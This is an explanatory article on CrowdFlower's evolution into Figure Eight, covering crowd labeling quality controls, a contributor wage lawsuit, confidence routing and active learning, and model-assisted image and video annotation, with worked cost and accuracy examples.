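# CrowdFlower's shift to human-in-the-loop machine learning and its renaming as Figure Eight

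## How CrowdFlower's crowd labeling worked before 2015

CrowdFlower was a San Francisco company that paid a large online crowd to do small tasks for business customers, such as sorting documents, screening photographs and checking business listings. Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded it in 2007. The company began adding machine learning to the service in 2015 and took the name Figure Eight in April 2018. The data company Appen bought it in 2019. By then its business was human-in-the-loop machine learning, in which people label, check or correct a model's work as a regular step. How much of this was new depends on the company's earlier system, which was more elaborate than the word "crowd" suggests.

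### Training data

Most commercial machine learning models learn from training data, which are examples labeled with the right answer. To tell angry tweets from pleased ones, a model needs thousands of tweets that somebody has already sorted. Raw data rarely comes with the answers, so people have to supply them.

A model still needs human labels after it starts working. *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, a 2007 paper concerned with systems like Yahoo's travel and shopping pages, lists three uses for human labels: getting an automated system started, monitoring its quality, and refining it. The idea that people could be an ongoing part of an automated system was therefore in print the year CrowdFlower was founded.

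### From Dolores Labs to labor on demand

Biewald came to the business through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon opened in 2005, where companies posted small tasks that any registered worker could do for pay. At its height, more than 500,000 workers had signed up (Kauffman, 2026, *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*). Amazon closed the site on 30 September 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*).

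At the search company Powerset, Biewald spent a year turning internal processes into crowd tasks. He then did the same for other companies and had to solve the same two problems each time, quality and throughput. He described this in an interview, *CrowdSourcing Repetitive Tasks* (Mitra, 2011). He and Van Pelt left at the end of 2007 to sell the solution.

The founders first called the company Dolores Labs. One of its early experiments, a site named FaceStat, collected 20 million assessments of people's faces in three months. They came to feel the name Dolores Labs sounded too much like research, and launched as CrowdFlower at the TechCrunch50 conference in 2009.

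The service was harder to sell than to build. Biewald told Mitra that the founders needed a year to work out their pitch. They settled on scalability, because large companies could not predict how much data they would have to process, and a crowd could grow or shrink with the volume. The first customers were startups. The document-sharing site Scribd had CrowdFlower categorize millions of uploads when about 10,000 people did the company's work. By 2011, a little over a million people did. Photo moderation became a separate product, and the 2012 version let customers choose between a stricter and a looser set of rules for acceptable photos.

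In much of this work, customers used the answers directly rather than to train a model. According to court records from a later lawsuit, the most common type of task was verifying business listings, where a customer might want a correct address. The same system could also produce training data, which eventually became the main reason to buy it.

CrowdFlower found its workers through Mechanical Turk at first and later through other suppliers too. By the mid-2010s it had more than 50 partner channels, which together gave it access to over 5 million workers. The company paid them per task and called them contributors.

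### One job, step by step

A customer began by uploading a table in which each row was one item, such as a tweet, an image, or a business listing. The customer then wrote instructions and chose the settings. *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021), a user's guide, lists the main settings as the number of rows on a page of work, the price per page, and the number of judgments per row. A judgment is one contributor's answer on one item, and the default was three per row.

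In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images*, Irshad, Oh and colleagues (2016) used the platform to score 5,483 images of breast cancer tissue from 1,909 patients. Contributors with no training in pathology estimated what share of the cancer cell nuclei had stained brown and picked one of four classes. Although the study appeared after 2015, the job used the older crowd workflow, which did not include a model.

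Before the job opened, pathologists labeled 250 images to serve as test questions, which are items whose answers the customer already knows. Each contributor started with a quiz of five test questions. Those who passed moved on to pages with four new images and one test question that looked exactly like the others. Anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 60% lost access to the job. Contributors had to spend at least ten seconds on each page, to prevent rushing, and could give no more than 500 judgments each, so that no one person dominated the results.

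These filters removed most contributors. Of the 268 who took the quiz, 113 passed, and 52 of those later failed on the hidden questions. That left 61 trusted contributors from a nominal pool of 5 million. The job collected 16,449 labels, or about 270 per trusted contributor if only their labels counted.

### How the answers became one answer

The platform gave each contributor a trust score, which is that person's accuracy on the job's test questions, from 0 to 1. It then combined the judgments on an item by adding up trust instead of counting heads. For each answer,

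agreement score = (sum of the trust scores of those who chose the answer) ÷ (sum of the trust scores of everyone who judged the item)

and the answer with the highest score won. The company called this number "confidence". "Agreement score" is the safer name, because a machine learning model also has a confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own best answer, and the two are easily confused.

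Suppose three contributors with trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 judge a tweet, and the first and third call it positive. The score for "positive" is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 1.6 ÷ 2.4 = 0.67. Had the first and second agreed instead, it would have been 1.7 ÷ 2.4 = 0.71. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* works through a larger case, in which eight people identify the filling of a burrito. The trust behind "beef" comes to 4.4703 out of a total of 7.2505, so beef wins with a score of about 0.62. (Appen also publishes a figure that it does call agreement. As Appen's *How to Calculate Overall Unit Agreement* explains, that one is a plain share of responses with no weighting by trust.)

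The score measures consensus, which is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it appears. Three contributors who all agree produce a score of 1.0 whether their trust scores are all 0.6 or all 0.95.

Trust weighting also changes few results at the default settings. If everyone on the job has a trust score of at least 0.6, any two contributors together hold at least 1.2, so a third can't outweigh two who agree. With three judgments per item, trust can only decide the cases in which all three people give different answers. The cancer study fits this reasoning. Irshad and colleagues found that a simple majority vote did slightly better than trust weighting. When the labels were reduced to positive and negative, the simple vote matched the pathologists on 83% of cases, compared with 81% for trust weighting. Trust scores seem to have helped mainly by removing people from the job, and much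 less by weighting the answers of those who stayed.

Three judgments, however, looks like a sensible default. In a pilot on 380 images, the same researchers collected ten labels per image and found no significant gain in accuracy beyond the third. They measured accuracy against pathologists' labels, which were themselves imprecise, since the pathologists agreed with one another only moderately.

### What the company learned about test questions

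If test questions did most of the work, it mattered how customers chose them. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, ran an experiment on this; three of the four authors, Biewald among them, worked at CrowdFlower. (They called their test questions "training data", since the questions trained the workers.)

Contributors judged 1,280 results from an online retailer's product search as matching the query, not matching, off topic or spam. In the test set, 82.67% of results were "not matching". The researchers ran five versions of the job at the same time on Mechanical Turk, identical except for the mix of correct answers to the test questions. The share of "not matching" answers ranged from 8% to 84%, the latter close to the true proportion. The middle version was nearly even, with 47.3% "not matching" and 45.3% "matching". Contributors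 had to complete 20 test questions before any paid work, then answered five more for every 20 results, and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong.

Individual contributors were most accurate, averaging 79%, when the mix of test questions mirrored the real data. Majority voting was most accurate with an even mix, at 87.67%, compared with 85% for the mix that mirrored the data. Both majority-vote scores beat the 82.67% that always answering "not matching" would have scored, but the average contributor in every group fell below it.

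Le and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring: people notice that one answer is usually right and start to expect it. That probably explains why the vote got worse even as individuals improved, because a vote cannot cancel an error that most of the voters share. The experiment was small. Only 116 of the 255 people who came to the task passed the training, between 17 and 37 per version, and the paper reports no test of whether a gap of under three points could be chance. Its advice to balance the right answers among the test questions is easy enough to follow anyway.

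Supplying test questions was a harder problem, because people had to write them and returning contributors could memorize the answers. *Programmatic Gold* (2011), by David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower, described a way to generate the questions with software. The program planted typical errors in items with known answers, and contributors who missed an error got feedback on that mistake. The paper reported less manual work and better results. The method automated supervision of the crowd four years before the company sold any machine learning, but people still did the labeling.

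### What a job cost and what contributors earned

In a job that CrowdFlower publicized in 2014, 1,400 contributors sorted 27,000 tweets by sentiment within 24 hours of Apple's announcement of its watch, and the customer paid $280, according to Finovate, a financial technology conference series that gave CrowdFlower a prize that year. That is about one cent per tweet, or an average of 20 cents per contributor before anyone else took a share.

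Contributors were paid by the task, not by the hour. In 2011 Biewald said that categorizing a document paid around five cents, while visiting a business to photograph it might pay $10 to $70. The search experiment paid 20 cents for 25 results. Le and colleagues described this as an extremely high rate for Mechanical Turk, chosen partly to attract dishonest workers for the study. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour at that rate, a person would have had to judge a result every four seconds. The 33 people who failed the training in that experiment earned nothing.

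Earnings were also very uneven. When asked later in his interview with Mitra what a typical contributor earned, Biewald said a "95/5 rule" probably applied, with a few people doing a large amount of work. He thought a person in a developing country could make a fairly good living, while in the United States it was part-time work, often for parents at home or disabled people who had difficulty going out. Kauffman, who took up Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a serious illness and relied on it as a full-time job, disputes that workers freely accept low pay in exchange for flexibility. Her account concerns Mechanical Turk as a whole, but CrowdFlower hired from the same pool.

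In October 2012, Christopher Otey and Mary Greth, who had done CrowdFlower tasks through Mechanical Turk, sued the company and both founders. They alleged that CrowdFlower classified its contributors as independent contractors and paid them less than the federal and Oregon minimum wages. The court never ruled on either point. Judge Jon Tigar rejected two proposed settlements, the second partly because unclaimed money would have gone back to the company, and approved a third on 2 July 2015. Under that settlement, CrowdFlower would pay $585,507, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2015). About $298,000 of that would go to an estimated 19,992 contributors in the United States, in awards of $2.09 to $3,230.49. Most of the rest would cover lawyers and administration.

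Those awards allow a rough estimate of what people had earned. Each award was a fixed share of the person's earnings, and the settlement covered only people who had earned at least $5. If the smallest award, $2.09, went to someone who had earned $5, the share was about 42 cents on the dollar. The whole group would then have earned about $712,000 since October 2009, or about $36 each. The top earner would have made around $7,700, but nearly everyone else would have made very little.

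The parties also argued that CrowdFlower probably could not have paid a large judgment, and the judge accepted sealed financial evidence on this point.

The settlement took longer to carry out. Many contributors had registered under screen names, and 636 had addresses abroad. In October 2015, the judge in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) refused a request to exclude the contributors with addresses abroad. He approved an amended settlement on 26 January 2016, as Penton (2016) reported in *Crowdsourcing Workers' Deal Edits OK'd In Min. Wage Suit*.

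### Why the price never fell

The number of pages to pay for in a crowd job equals the number of items times the judgments per item, divided by the number of new items on each page. For the cancer images, that is 5,483 × 3 ÷ 4, or about 4,100 pages. Doubling the number of images would have doubled the number of pages, with the price per page unchanged. One image in five was a test question, so a fifth of the contributors' work on those pages produced no new label.

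The 27,000th tweet cost as much to label as the first, although by then the job had produced thousands of examples of positive tweets. A customer could use those examples to train a model outside the job, but the next batch of tweets still went to the crowd at the full rate. Trust scores also measured a contributor's accuracy on only one job.

Tatiana Josephy, CrowdFlower's vice president of product, told Finovate that people were best used on "low confidence data" that computers handle poorly, such as a fuzzy image. But the workflow CrowdFlower was selling at the time also sent people the sharp images, which wasted some of their effort.

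## How uncertain cases were sent to people: CrowdFlower AI and active learning

On 14 October 2015, the company announced CrowdFlower AI, which would let customers stop paying people for easy items. A model would answer the items it was confident about, and contributors would answer the rest.

### Two versions of the product

The first version was a module in the existing platform, for jobs such as sentiment analysis and sorting data into categories. CrowdFlower (2015) planned a private beta that quarter and a general release in early 2016. It promised the module would work with outside machine learning tools, including the free library scikit-learn, Google Prediction and IBM Watson, so customers could avoid depending on one vendor.

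The version announced on 26 September 2016 ran on Azure Machine Learning, a Microsoft cloud service for building and running models. Microsoft had invested in CrowdFlower earlier that year. CrowdFlower (2016) named no other supplier, though it did not say it had dropped the others. According to Finovate's *CrowdFlower Brings AI to Business Processes via Partnership with Microsoft*, Robin Bordoli, by then the chief executive, wrote on the company blog that the Microsoft version was a year in the making. If so, work on it began around the time the company was promising freedom from vendors.

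The intended customer had also changed. In AI Business' *CrowdFlower's Robin Bordoli* (2016), Bordoli explained that the Azure version was for companies that wanted to automate a process such as sorting support tickets but had no machine learning experts. Such companies have little use for a choice of libraries. CrowdFlower (2016) had already claimed in its June 2016 funding announcement that its platform could turn plain English instructions into models that replaced people in part of a business process. Contributors followed the instructions to label data, and the model learned from their labels.

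The rule for sending items to people hardly changed between versions. In both, the customer set a confidence level, and items below it went to contributors.

### The loop

For example, a company might want to sort support tickets into billing, delivery and returns. It uploads a first batch, which contributors label in the usual way. A model trained on those labels then outputs a category and a model confidence for each new ticket.

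Suppose the customer sets the threshold at 0.90. In confidence routing, the platform accepts the model's answer on any ticket that scores at least 0.90 and sends the others to contributors. It returns the contributors' answers to the customer and adds them to the training data, so that the next version of the model can learn from the tickets on which the previous version scored below the threshold.

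CrowdFlower's product announcements described the threshold but not this return of answers to the model, which Biewald (2016) described in *Human-in-the-Loop is the Future of Machine Learning*. Biewald compared the loop to a cash machine that reads most checks by itself and asks the customer to type the amount when the handwriting is too loopy. Biewald thought it was usually not too difficult to reach about 80% accuracy with a model alone, but incredibly difficult to reach 98% or 99%.

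Some of CrowdFlower's customers had already built the loop themselves. O'Reilly's *Real-World Active Learning*, a report from early 2015, describes one built at GoDaddy by a team that maintained online listings for small businesses. The team's software could match "Joe's Pizza" with "Joe's Pizzas" on its own. People on CrowdFlower decided whether "Joe's Pizza" and "Joe's Italian" were the same restaurant, and their answers were used to retrain the software. CrowdFlower AI packaged this arrangement for customers who could not build it. Confidence thresholds have since become an ordinary feature of business software. UiPath's *AI Center user guide*, for example, covers human checks on model predictions that fall below a set confidence.

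### What routing is worth

Biewald's main commercial argument, from the interview *Shaping the Future of AI Through Entrepreneurship With Lukas Biewald* (Moehring, 2022), is that automating 60% of a process reliably is worth more than automating all of it badly. Most businesses can't use a process that is right only 60% of the time. But if the model handles only the 60% of cases it gets right, and people handle the rest, the business may cut its costs by 60%.

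This argument is incomplete because knowing that a model is right 60% of the time does not show which of its answers are correct. Those answers have to be selected by confidence score, and some wrong ones will score high enough to be accepted.

Suppose a company has 10,000 support tickets and pays for three judgments on each, at 5 cents a judgment. Assume that it already has a trained model that costs nothing to run, and that contributors make no mistakes.

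| Arrangement | Paid to contributors | Model errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| People label all 10,000 tickets | $1,500 | 0 |
| Model takes 6,000, with 97% accuracy on those | $600 | 180 |
| Model takes 6,000, with 90% accuracy on those | $600 | 600 |
| Model takes all 10,000, with 80% accuracy | $0 | 2,000 |

The cheapest arrangement depends on how much an error costs. At 97% accuracy, routing uncertain cases to people costs $600 more than full automation and avoids 1,820 errors, so it saves money overall if an error costs more than about 33 cents. Compared with using people for everything, it costs $900 less and adds 180 errors, so it saves money overall if an error costs less than $5. At 90% accuracy, routing is cheapest only if an error costs between about 43 cents and $1.50.

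Biewald's argument holds within that range. A misfiled support ticket may well fall within it, since somebody only has to forward the ticket. A wrong check amount probably falls outside it, and a bank might reasonably want people to review far more than 40% of the checks.

When routing saved customers money, it also reduced CrowdFlower's income. The company took a commission of roughly 20% on what customers paid for labels, according to Harvard D3's *CrowdFlower*, a student essay. In the invented example, routing would cut that commission from $300 to $120. The essay describes a dilemma for CrowdFlower, since customers would need the crowd less as the models improved. The company therefore had a reason to charge for software as well as for labels.

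### Answering an item and teaching the model

Confidence routing and active learning are easy to confuse because both tend to pick items on which the model is uncertain. Confidence routing determines whether the model or a person answers an item now, while active learning selects the items whose labels would improve the model most.

Suppose 500 tickets arrive with the same confusing error message. Routing sends all 500 to contributors because every customer is waiting for a reply. A handful of labels might be enough to train the model, and the rest of the money would be better spent labeling a different kind of ticket. Active learning can also select old tickets that no longer need sorting. It can stop when the model is good enough, while routing continues as long as uncertain tickets arrive.

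CrowdFlower's publicity did not distinguish active learning from sending uncertain cases to people. CrowdFlower (2017) compared its approach to a teacher who tests students in order to concentrate on what they are getting wrong, and described the method as giving high-confidence cases to the model and low-confidence cases to people. Lorica (2017), introducing an interview with Biewald in *Data preparation in the age of deep learning*, called this same division of work active learning. After the company changed its name, two of its staff, Munro and Mirsharif, wrote in *The Essential Guide to Training Data* that human-in-the-loop workflows are "sometimes called active learning", but added that the term often refers to tuning an algorithm.

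The confusion between active learning and confidence routing is understandable because they sometimes use the same test. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a form of active learning in which items arrive one at a time and the system either requests a label or moves on. In its simplest version, the system requests a label whenever uncertainty passes a set threshold, as in confidence routing. The more common form ranks a whole pool of unlabeled items, which a threshold alone does not do.

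CrowdFlower's 2015 and 2016 announcements of the product do not mention such a ranking, which suggests that CrowdFlower AI was mainly a product for routing uncertain items to people. Feeding their answers back may have improved the model, but the items had not been selected for that purpose.

### How to choose what to label

The standard selection rules define uncertainty differently. Here, *p₁* is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer on an item, and *p₂* is the probability it assigns to its second most likely answer.

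- Least confidence is 1 − *p₁*. The rule picks the item with the highest value.
- Margin is *p₁* − *p₂*. The rule picks the item with the lowest value, where the top two answers are closest.
- Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all the possible answers. The rule picks the item with the highest value, where the probability is most spread out.
- Disagreement needs several models, each with one vote. One common measure, vote entropy, is −Σ *v* ln *v*, where *v* is the share of the models voting for an answer. The rule again picks the highest value.

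Here are four invented tickets, with one model's probabilities for each category and the votes of five models:

| Ticket | Billing | Delivery | Returns | Votes | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | Vote entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 5–0 | **0.54** | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 5–0 | 0.51 | **0.01** | 0.81 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5–0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.04** | 0 |
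| D | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3–2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.64 | **0.67** |

Each rule picks a different ticket. Ticket B ranks first on margin because billing and delivery are close, but third on entropy because returns is almost ruled out. Ticket D looks safe if the customer sees only one model, and the first three rules all rank it last. The uncertainty shows only when the other models' predictions are compared. On a yes-or-no job, which has only two categories, the first three rules always rank items in the same order, so it makes no difference which of them the customer uses.

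In the O'Reilly report, Biewald recommended using both uncertainty and disagreement to choose which items to label. He also advised labeling items that were likely to influence the model and favoring regions where the data is dense. Biewald recognized that favoring dense regions conflicts with the other advice. Uncertain items are often unusual, and a model trained mostly on unusual items may do worse on ordinary ones.

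### Where the loop breaks

Routing errors are hardest to notice when a model is confident and wrong. If the threshold is 0.97 but the model is right only 90% of the time above it, the company in the invented example gets 600 errors when it expected no more than 180. Contributors never see those tickets, so nobody catches the errors. The tickets also don't come back as training data, so the next model may well repeat the mistake.

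Customers were starting to use deep learning models, which can rarely represent their own uncertainty. Yang, Drake and colleagues (2018) noted this weakness in *Leveraging Crowdsourcing Data For Deep Active Learning*, a study for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They worked around it with dropout, running the same input several times with different parts of the network switched off. If the answers vary, the system treats the item as uncertain.

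New kinds of cases cause similar trouble. If the company starts selling a product that did not exist when contributors labeled the first batch, the model may assign every complaint about it to billing with high confidence. Bordoli cited Facebook as a warning. In the summer of 2016 it fully automated its Trending feature, which then published fake news stories. But a confidence threshold would have caught those stories only if the algorithm had assigned them low confidence.

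A partial remedy is to send people a random sample of the model's confident answers. Checking 300 of the 6,000 accepted tickets would cost $45 at the invented prices. It should find about 9 errors if the accuracy is 97% and about 30 if it is 90%, a large enough difference to tell the two apart in most samples. The Harvard essay lists this kind of audit among the ways developers could use CrowdFlower's platform, but a customer had to choose to pay for it.

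The loop also needs many labels before it can reduce the work left to people. Munro and Mirsharif warned that models built on a few thousand rows are generally not robust enough for large-scale business use. Ground Truth, a labeling service that Amazon launched later, requires at least 1,250 labeled records before it will label anything automatically, and Packt's *Using active learning to reduce labeling time* suggests 5,000 as a rule of thumb. If the company in the example started with no labels, the first 5,000 would cost it $750. If the model could then label 60% of the remaining 5,000 tickets, people would label the other 2,000 for $300. The total would be $1,050, a saving of 30% instead of the 60% calculated earlier. The loop therefore suits a steady stream of similar work much better than a single job.

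The training set can also drift, gradually filling up with odd cases if only the doubtful tickets return to the model. A common fix is to multiply an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other items, so that unusual items score low. In his 2016 article, Biewald wrote that tough examples make the best training data, but left out his earlier warning about dense regions.

Biewald had run into a related problem at Yahoo, where his team wanted to improve the top ten search results. They first trained the model only on results that the existing algorithm ranked highly. The training data therefore left out most of the bad pages on the web, and the model put some completely irrelevant ones in the top ten. Results improved dramatically after the team labeled similar pages and added them to the training data.

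People also make more mistakes on hard items. Panos Ipeirotis, a crowdsourcing researcher, once asked contributors to name the wife of astronaut Neil Armstrong. The options were "Apollo", "Gemini", "Laika", "None of the above" and "I do not know". Some chose Laika, a dog that the Soviet Union sent into space, presumably because it was the only option that sounded like a woman's name. If five people make the same plausible but wrong guess, the agreement score is 1.0, and CrowdFlower's loop would use that guess to train the model.

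More labels don't always help. A reader commented under Biewald's article that many real datasets don't contain patterns strong enough for more than 80% accuracy. If the only text in a ticket is "it doesn't work", neither the crowd nor a better model can tell which category it belongs in.

### Measured savings

The benefits of choosing which examples to label were well established before CrowdFlower sold anything based on the idea. Settles reports a test in which models sorted 2,000 messages from online discussion groups into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, a model trained on the posts it was least certain about reached 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for one trained on random posts. Biewald showed a similar baseball-and-hockey experiment in a 2014 conference talk, in which 20 chosen labels did as well as 40 random ones, at about 80% accuracy. Both are small demonstrations on an easy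 task with two possible answers.

Mozafari, Sarkar and colleagues (2012), in *Active Learning for Crowd-Sourced Databases*, tested two methods on 18 datasets. One favored the items on which the model was least certain, and the other also considered the model's current accuracy. They measured uncertainty by retraining the model on random resamples of its data and comparing the answers, an approach that works with almost any model.

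When the system chose items in several rounds and learned from each round, it needed on average a seventh as many questions as random selection to reach the same quality. When it chose all the items at once, it needed a hundredth as many, measured against a different baseline. In that version, the crowd's answers never trained the model and only replaced its answers on the chosen items, which is close to confidence routing. Because the baselines differ, the two figures do not show that routing is better than training the model on the crowd's answers. Mozafari and colleagues expected several rounds to give fewer errors for the same budget.

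Compared with an existing active learning method, the savings were smaller, at 44 times for a single round and 4.5 times for several rounds. Only three of the 18 datasets used labels from a real crowd. The researchers also varied the number of people per question according to the question's difficulty, whereas CrowdFlower's default was three judgments for every question.

These ratios are for models from 2012, which had to learn a task almost entirely from its labels. Today's language models can sort tickets from a written instruction, without any labeled examples. Choosing the first labels well therefore probably helps less than it did, though the customer still needs to know which of the model's answers to trust.

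CrowdFlower does not seem to have published a comparable test of its own product. It promised lower cost and higher speed in its announcements, but did not report how many items the models took over, how accurate they were, or what any customer saved. Munro and Mirsharif report that a model with a 13% error rate became nearly twice as accurate with twice the training data, and that its error rate fell below 5% with four times as much. These figures show the benefit of buying more labels, but CrowdFlower AI was supposed to reduce the number customers had to buy.

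It is also unclear how many customers used the loop. Biewald told Moehring that the vast majority did, but gave no count. In 2017 he had told Lorica that the company was "really in the business of getting people training data", and that some customers were asking for tens of millions of rows from the start. The guide by Munro and Mirsharif describes the service in five steps, from uploading the data to downloading the results, none of which involves a model.

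## How models sped up the labeling of images and video

CrowdFlower AI let a model handle some items without people. In the company's image and video tools, people still handled every image, but a model or other software did part of the work first. This is usually called model-assisted labeling, in which a model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it.

### Boxes and pixels

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, changed the size and content of customers' orders. The very large first orders that Biewald described to Lorica began around 2014 or 2015. Before that, customers typically asked for hundreds of thousands or millions of rows.

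Self-driving cars also needed labels that took longer to make. A car's software has to learn where a pedestrian is in an image, not just that one is there. The simplest way to mark an object's position is a bounding box, a rectangle that fits tightly around the object and carries a category such as "car". Pixel labeling is more exact, giving every pixel a category such as road, sidewalk or pedestrian.

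These labels are also harder to compare. Two people who sort a tweet either agree or disagree, but two people who box the same car rarely choose exactly the same corners. The standard measure is overlap, also known as intersection over union:

overlap = (area the two boxes share) ÷ (area they cover together)

Suppose two people draw boxes 100 pixels wide and 50 high around a car, but one box is 10 pixels further right. The boxes share 90 × 50 = 4,500 pixels and together cover 5,500, so the overlap is 0.82. If the car is far away and each box is only 20 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel difference reduces the overlap to 0.33.

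### Grouping pixels into chunks

When Biewald spoke to Lorica in May 2017, some companies were still labeling pixels in Photoshop. They bought licenses and had interns paint over each pedestrian and stretch of road, which could take more than an hour per image.

Biewald recommended having software first divide a photo into chunks of connected, similar pixels, much as Photoshop's magic wand does. A person then labels whole chunks instead of painting them. Biewald said this could cut the time to a couple of minutes, making labeling roughly 30 times faster. He gave no measurements, and the speedup depends on how well the chunks follow the edges of real objects. If one chunk contains both a dark trouser leg and the dark road behind it, somebody still has to separate them.

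On 17 May 2017, CrowdFlower announced image tools for drawing lines, drawing boxes and labeling pixels. Its customers' projects involved self-driving cars, products on shop shelves, drone and satellite pictures, and cancer cells. CrowdFlower (2017) promised customers they could label millions of images in "days and weeks, rather than months and years". It said the tools combined human and machine intelligence but did not explain what the machine did in each one.

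Even without a model, a big enough crowd could have delivered much of what was promised. Labeling a million images at two minutes each takes about 33,000 hours, which 1,000 people could finish in a week.

### Suggested boxes and merged boxes

In May 2018 the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, announced a private beta of Smart Bounding Box Annotation, in which the model's role was clearer than it had been a year earlier. The tool had two features.

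With the first, Predictive Bounding Boxes, a deep learning model drew boxes around the objects it detected with high confidence in an image. Contributors then confirmed, adjusted or removed each box. They presumably still had to draw boxes around anything the model had missed.

The second, Intelligent Bounding Box Aggregation, merged several contributors' boxes into one, as the trust-weighted vote did with their category labels. According to Figure Eight (2018), the model used the boxes, each contributor's past accuracy and the content of the image.

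The company did not publish that model, but it patented a simpler way to merge boxes. *Video object tracking* (Vajapey, Munro and colleagues, 2021) describes collecting boxes from more people until the boxes agree well enough. To measure agreement, the software divides the area all the boxes share by the area they cover together. If the result passes a threshold, the software merges the boxes by taking the shared area, the combined area or an average.

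For example, three people might draw boxes of the same height around a car, with these left and right edges:

| Person | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 200 |
| B | 104 | 206 |
| C | 110 | 208 |

All three boxes cover the 90 pixels from 110 to 200, and together they span the 108 pixels from 100 to 208, so their overlap is 90 ÷ 108 = 0.83. The merged box would be 90, 108 or about 100 pixels wide, depending on the method. Figure Eight advertised its merged boxes as accurate to a single pixel, but the edge of a blurry or half-hidden car is often uncertain by more than that.

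### How video tracking worked

Video multiplies the work, because the same car needs a box in every frame. Figure Eight's Video Object Tracking let a contributor draw the box once and have software carry it through the video. The patent, US 11,107,222, sets out the steps:

1. The software splits the video into frames. A contributor chooses one, draws a box around an object and picks a category.
2. The software gives the object an ID, which it keeps even if the object passes behind something or leaves the picture.
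3. Several trackers predict where the object will be in a later frame. The patent's example uses three. Two of them, Boosting and MIL, search the area around the object's last position. The third, GOTURN, is a neural network trained on pairs of frames from thousands of videos. It looks at an area twice the size of the box in the old frame and at the same area in the new one, then outputs the new box.
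4. The software compares each tracker's result with the contributor's original box, or with a saved picture of the object, and keeps the closest match.
5. If the confidence score of that match is below a set threshold, the software warns the contributor, for instance by changing the color of the box. If the object seems to have disappeared, it asks whether the object is still visible.
6. The contributor moves or redraws any box that is wrong.
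7. The software measures how far its corners were from the contributor's and uses the difference to adjust its next predictions. It can also retrain the tracker on the correction.

Some earlier tools moved boxes automatically but did not learn from corrections, according to Vajapey and colleagues. Step 7 was their answer to this.

Steps 4 and 5 can fail because they treat similar appearance as evidence of being the same object. In one version, the software compares only the average pixel value inside each box. A car that drives into the shade may get a low score even though its box is correct. If a tracker jumps to an identical taxi in the next lane, the score may be high, and the contributor gets no warning. A patent covers many possible versions of an invention, so customers may not have had all of these features.

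It is unclear how widely the tool was available at first. On 14 August 2018, Figure Eight (2018) announced that all customers could use it, but Appen's *Product Release Notes August 2018* (2018), dated the same day, list it as a private beta.

### Was it 100 times faster?

Figure Eight advertised the video tool as "up to a hundred times faster" than drawing a box around every object in every frame by hand.

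A 10-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so a person working by hand would draw 300 boxes per object. To be 100 times faster, that person would have to finish labeling an object, including checking the result, in the time it takes to draw three boxes. In *Efficient video annotation with visual interpolation and frame selection guidance*, Kuznetsova, Talati and colleagues (2020) cite estimates of 5.2 to 20 seconds per box. At 5.2 seconds, three boxes take about 16 seconds. Watching the clip once at normal speed takes 10 seconds, which leaves time to draw one box.

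That could work for a car in plain view that the tracker never loses. It is much less likely to work for a pedestrian in a crowd, who may need a new box each time they reappear.

The comparison also made the tool look better than it was. Frame-by-frame labeling was slow, taking hundreds or thousands of hours for one hour of video according to eWeek's *How Figure Eight Speeds Up Machine Learning With Video Object Tracking* (2018), but a common shortcut already existed. In linear interpolation, a person draws boxes on only some of the frames, and the software moves the box in a straight line between them. With a box every 30 frames and one on the last frame, the 10-second clip needs 11 boxes instead of 300, about 27 times fewer, without any machine learning. A tool 100 times faster than drawing every box would be less than four times faster than interpolation.

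Kuznetsova and colleagues at Google compared a baseline of linear interpolation with a neural tracker that could learn from boxes in several frames. Ten people used both methods to label one object in each of 180 videos. Labeling took a total of 6.96 hours with linear interpolation and 3.45 hours with the tracker. Quality was about the same, with 73% of boxes having an overlap above 0.7 with the reference labels under linear interpolation and 75% with the tracker.

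The same researchers found that people were poor at choosing which frames to label. In a simulation, labeling every 40th frame gave better results for the same number of boxes. Letting a model choose the frames saved a further 6.5% of the boxes.

*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment on a different video task, in which 18 volunteers marked where events began and ended. Each volunteer labeled five videos with a model's suggestions and five without. The suggestions cut labeling time by 35% for 72% of the volunteers.

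| Source | Task | Compared with | Speed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Biewald, in Lorica | Pixel labels | Painting in Photoshop | about 30× (estimate) |
| Figure Eight | Boxes in video | Drawing every box by hand | up to 100× (advertised) |
| Kuznetsova and colleagues | Boxes in video | Linear interpolation | 2.0× (measured) |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | Events in video | Same task without suggestions | 1.5× for most people (measured) |

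Neither experiment tested Figure Eight's tool, whose trackers may have done better or worse. But a customer who already used linear interpolation should probably have expected the work to go a few times faster at best.

### Why people miss the model's mistakes

Model-assisted labeling is only as good as the corrections, and people tend to accept a suggestion even when it is wrong.

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each corrected the boxes a model had drawn on 15 street images. The half who saw ordinary boxes were less likely to change a box the more uncertain the model was about its position. They mostly left the boxes it was least sure of alone and worked on ones that were already good.

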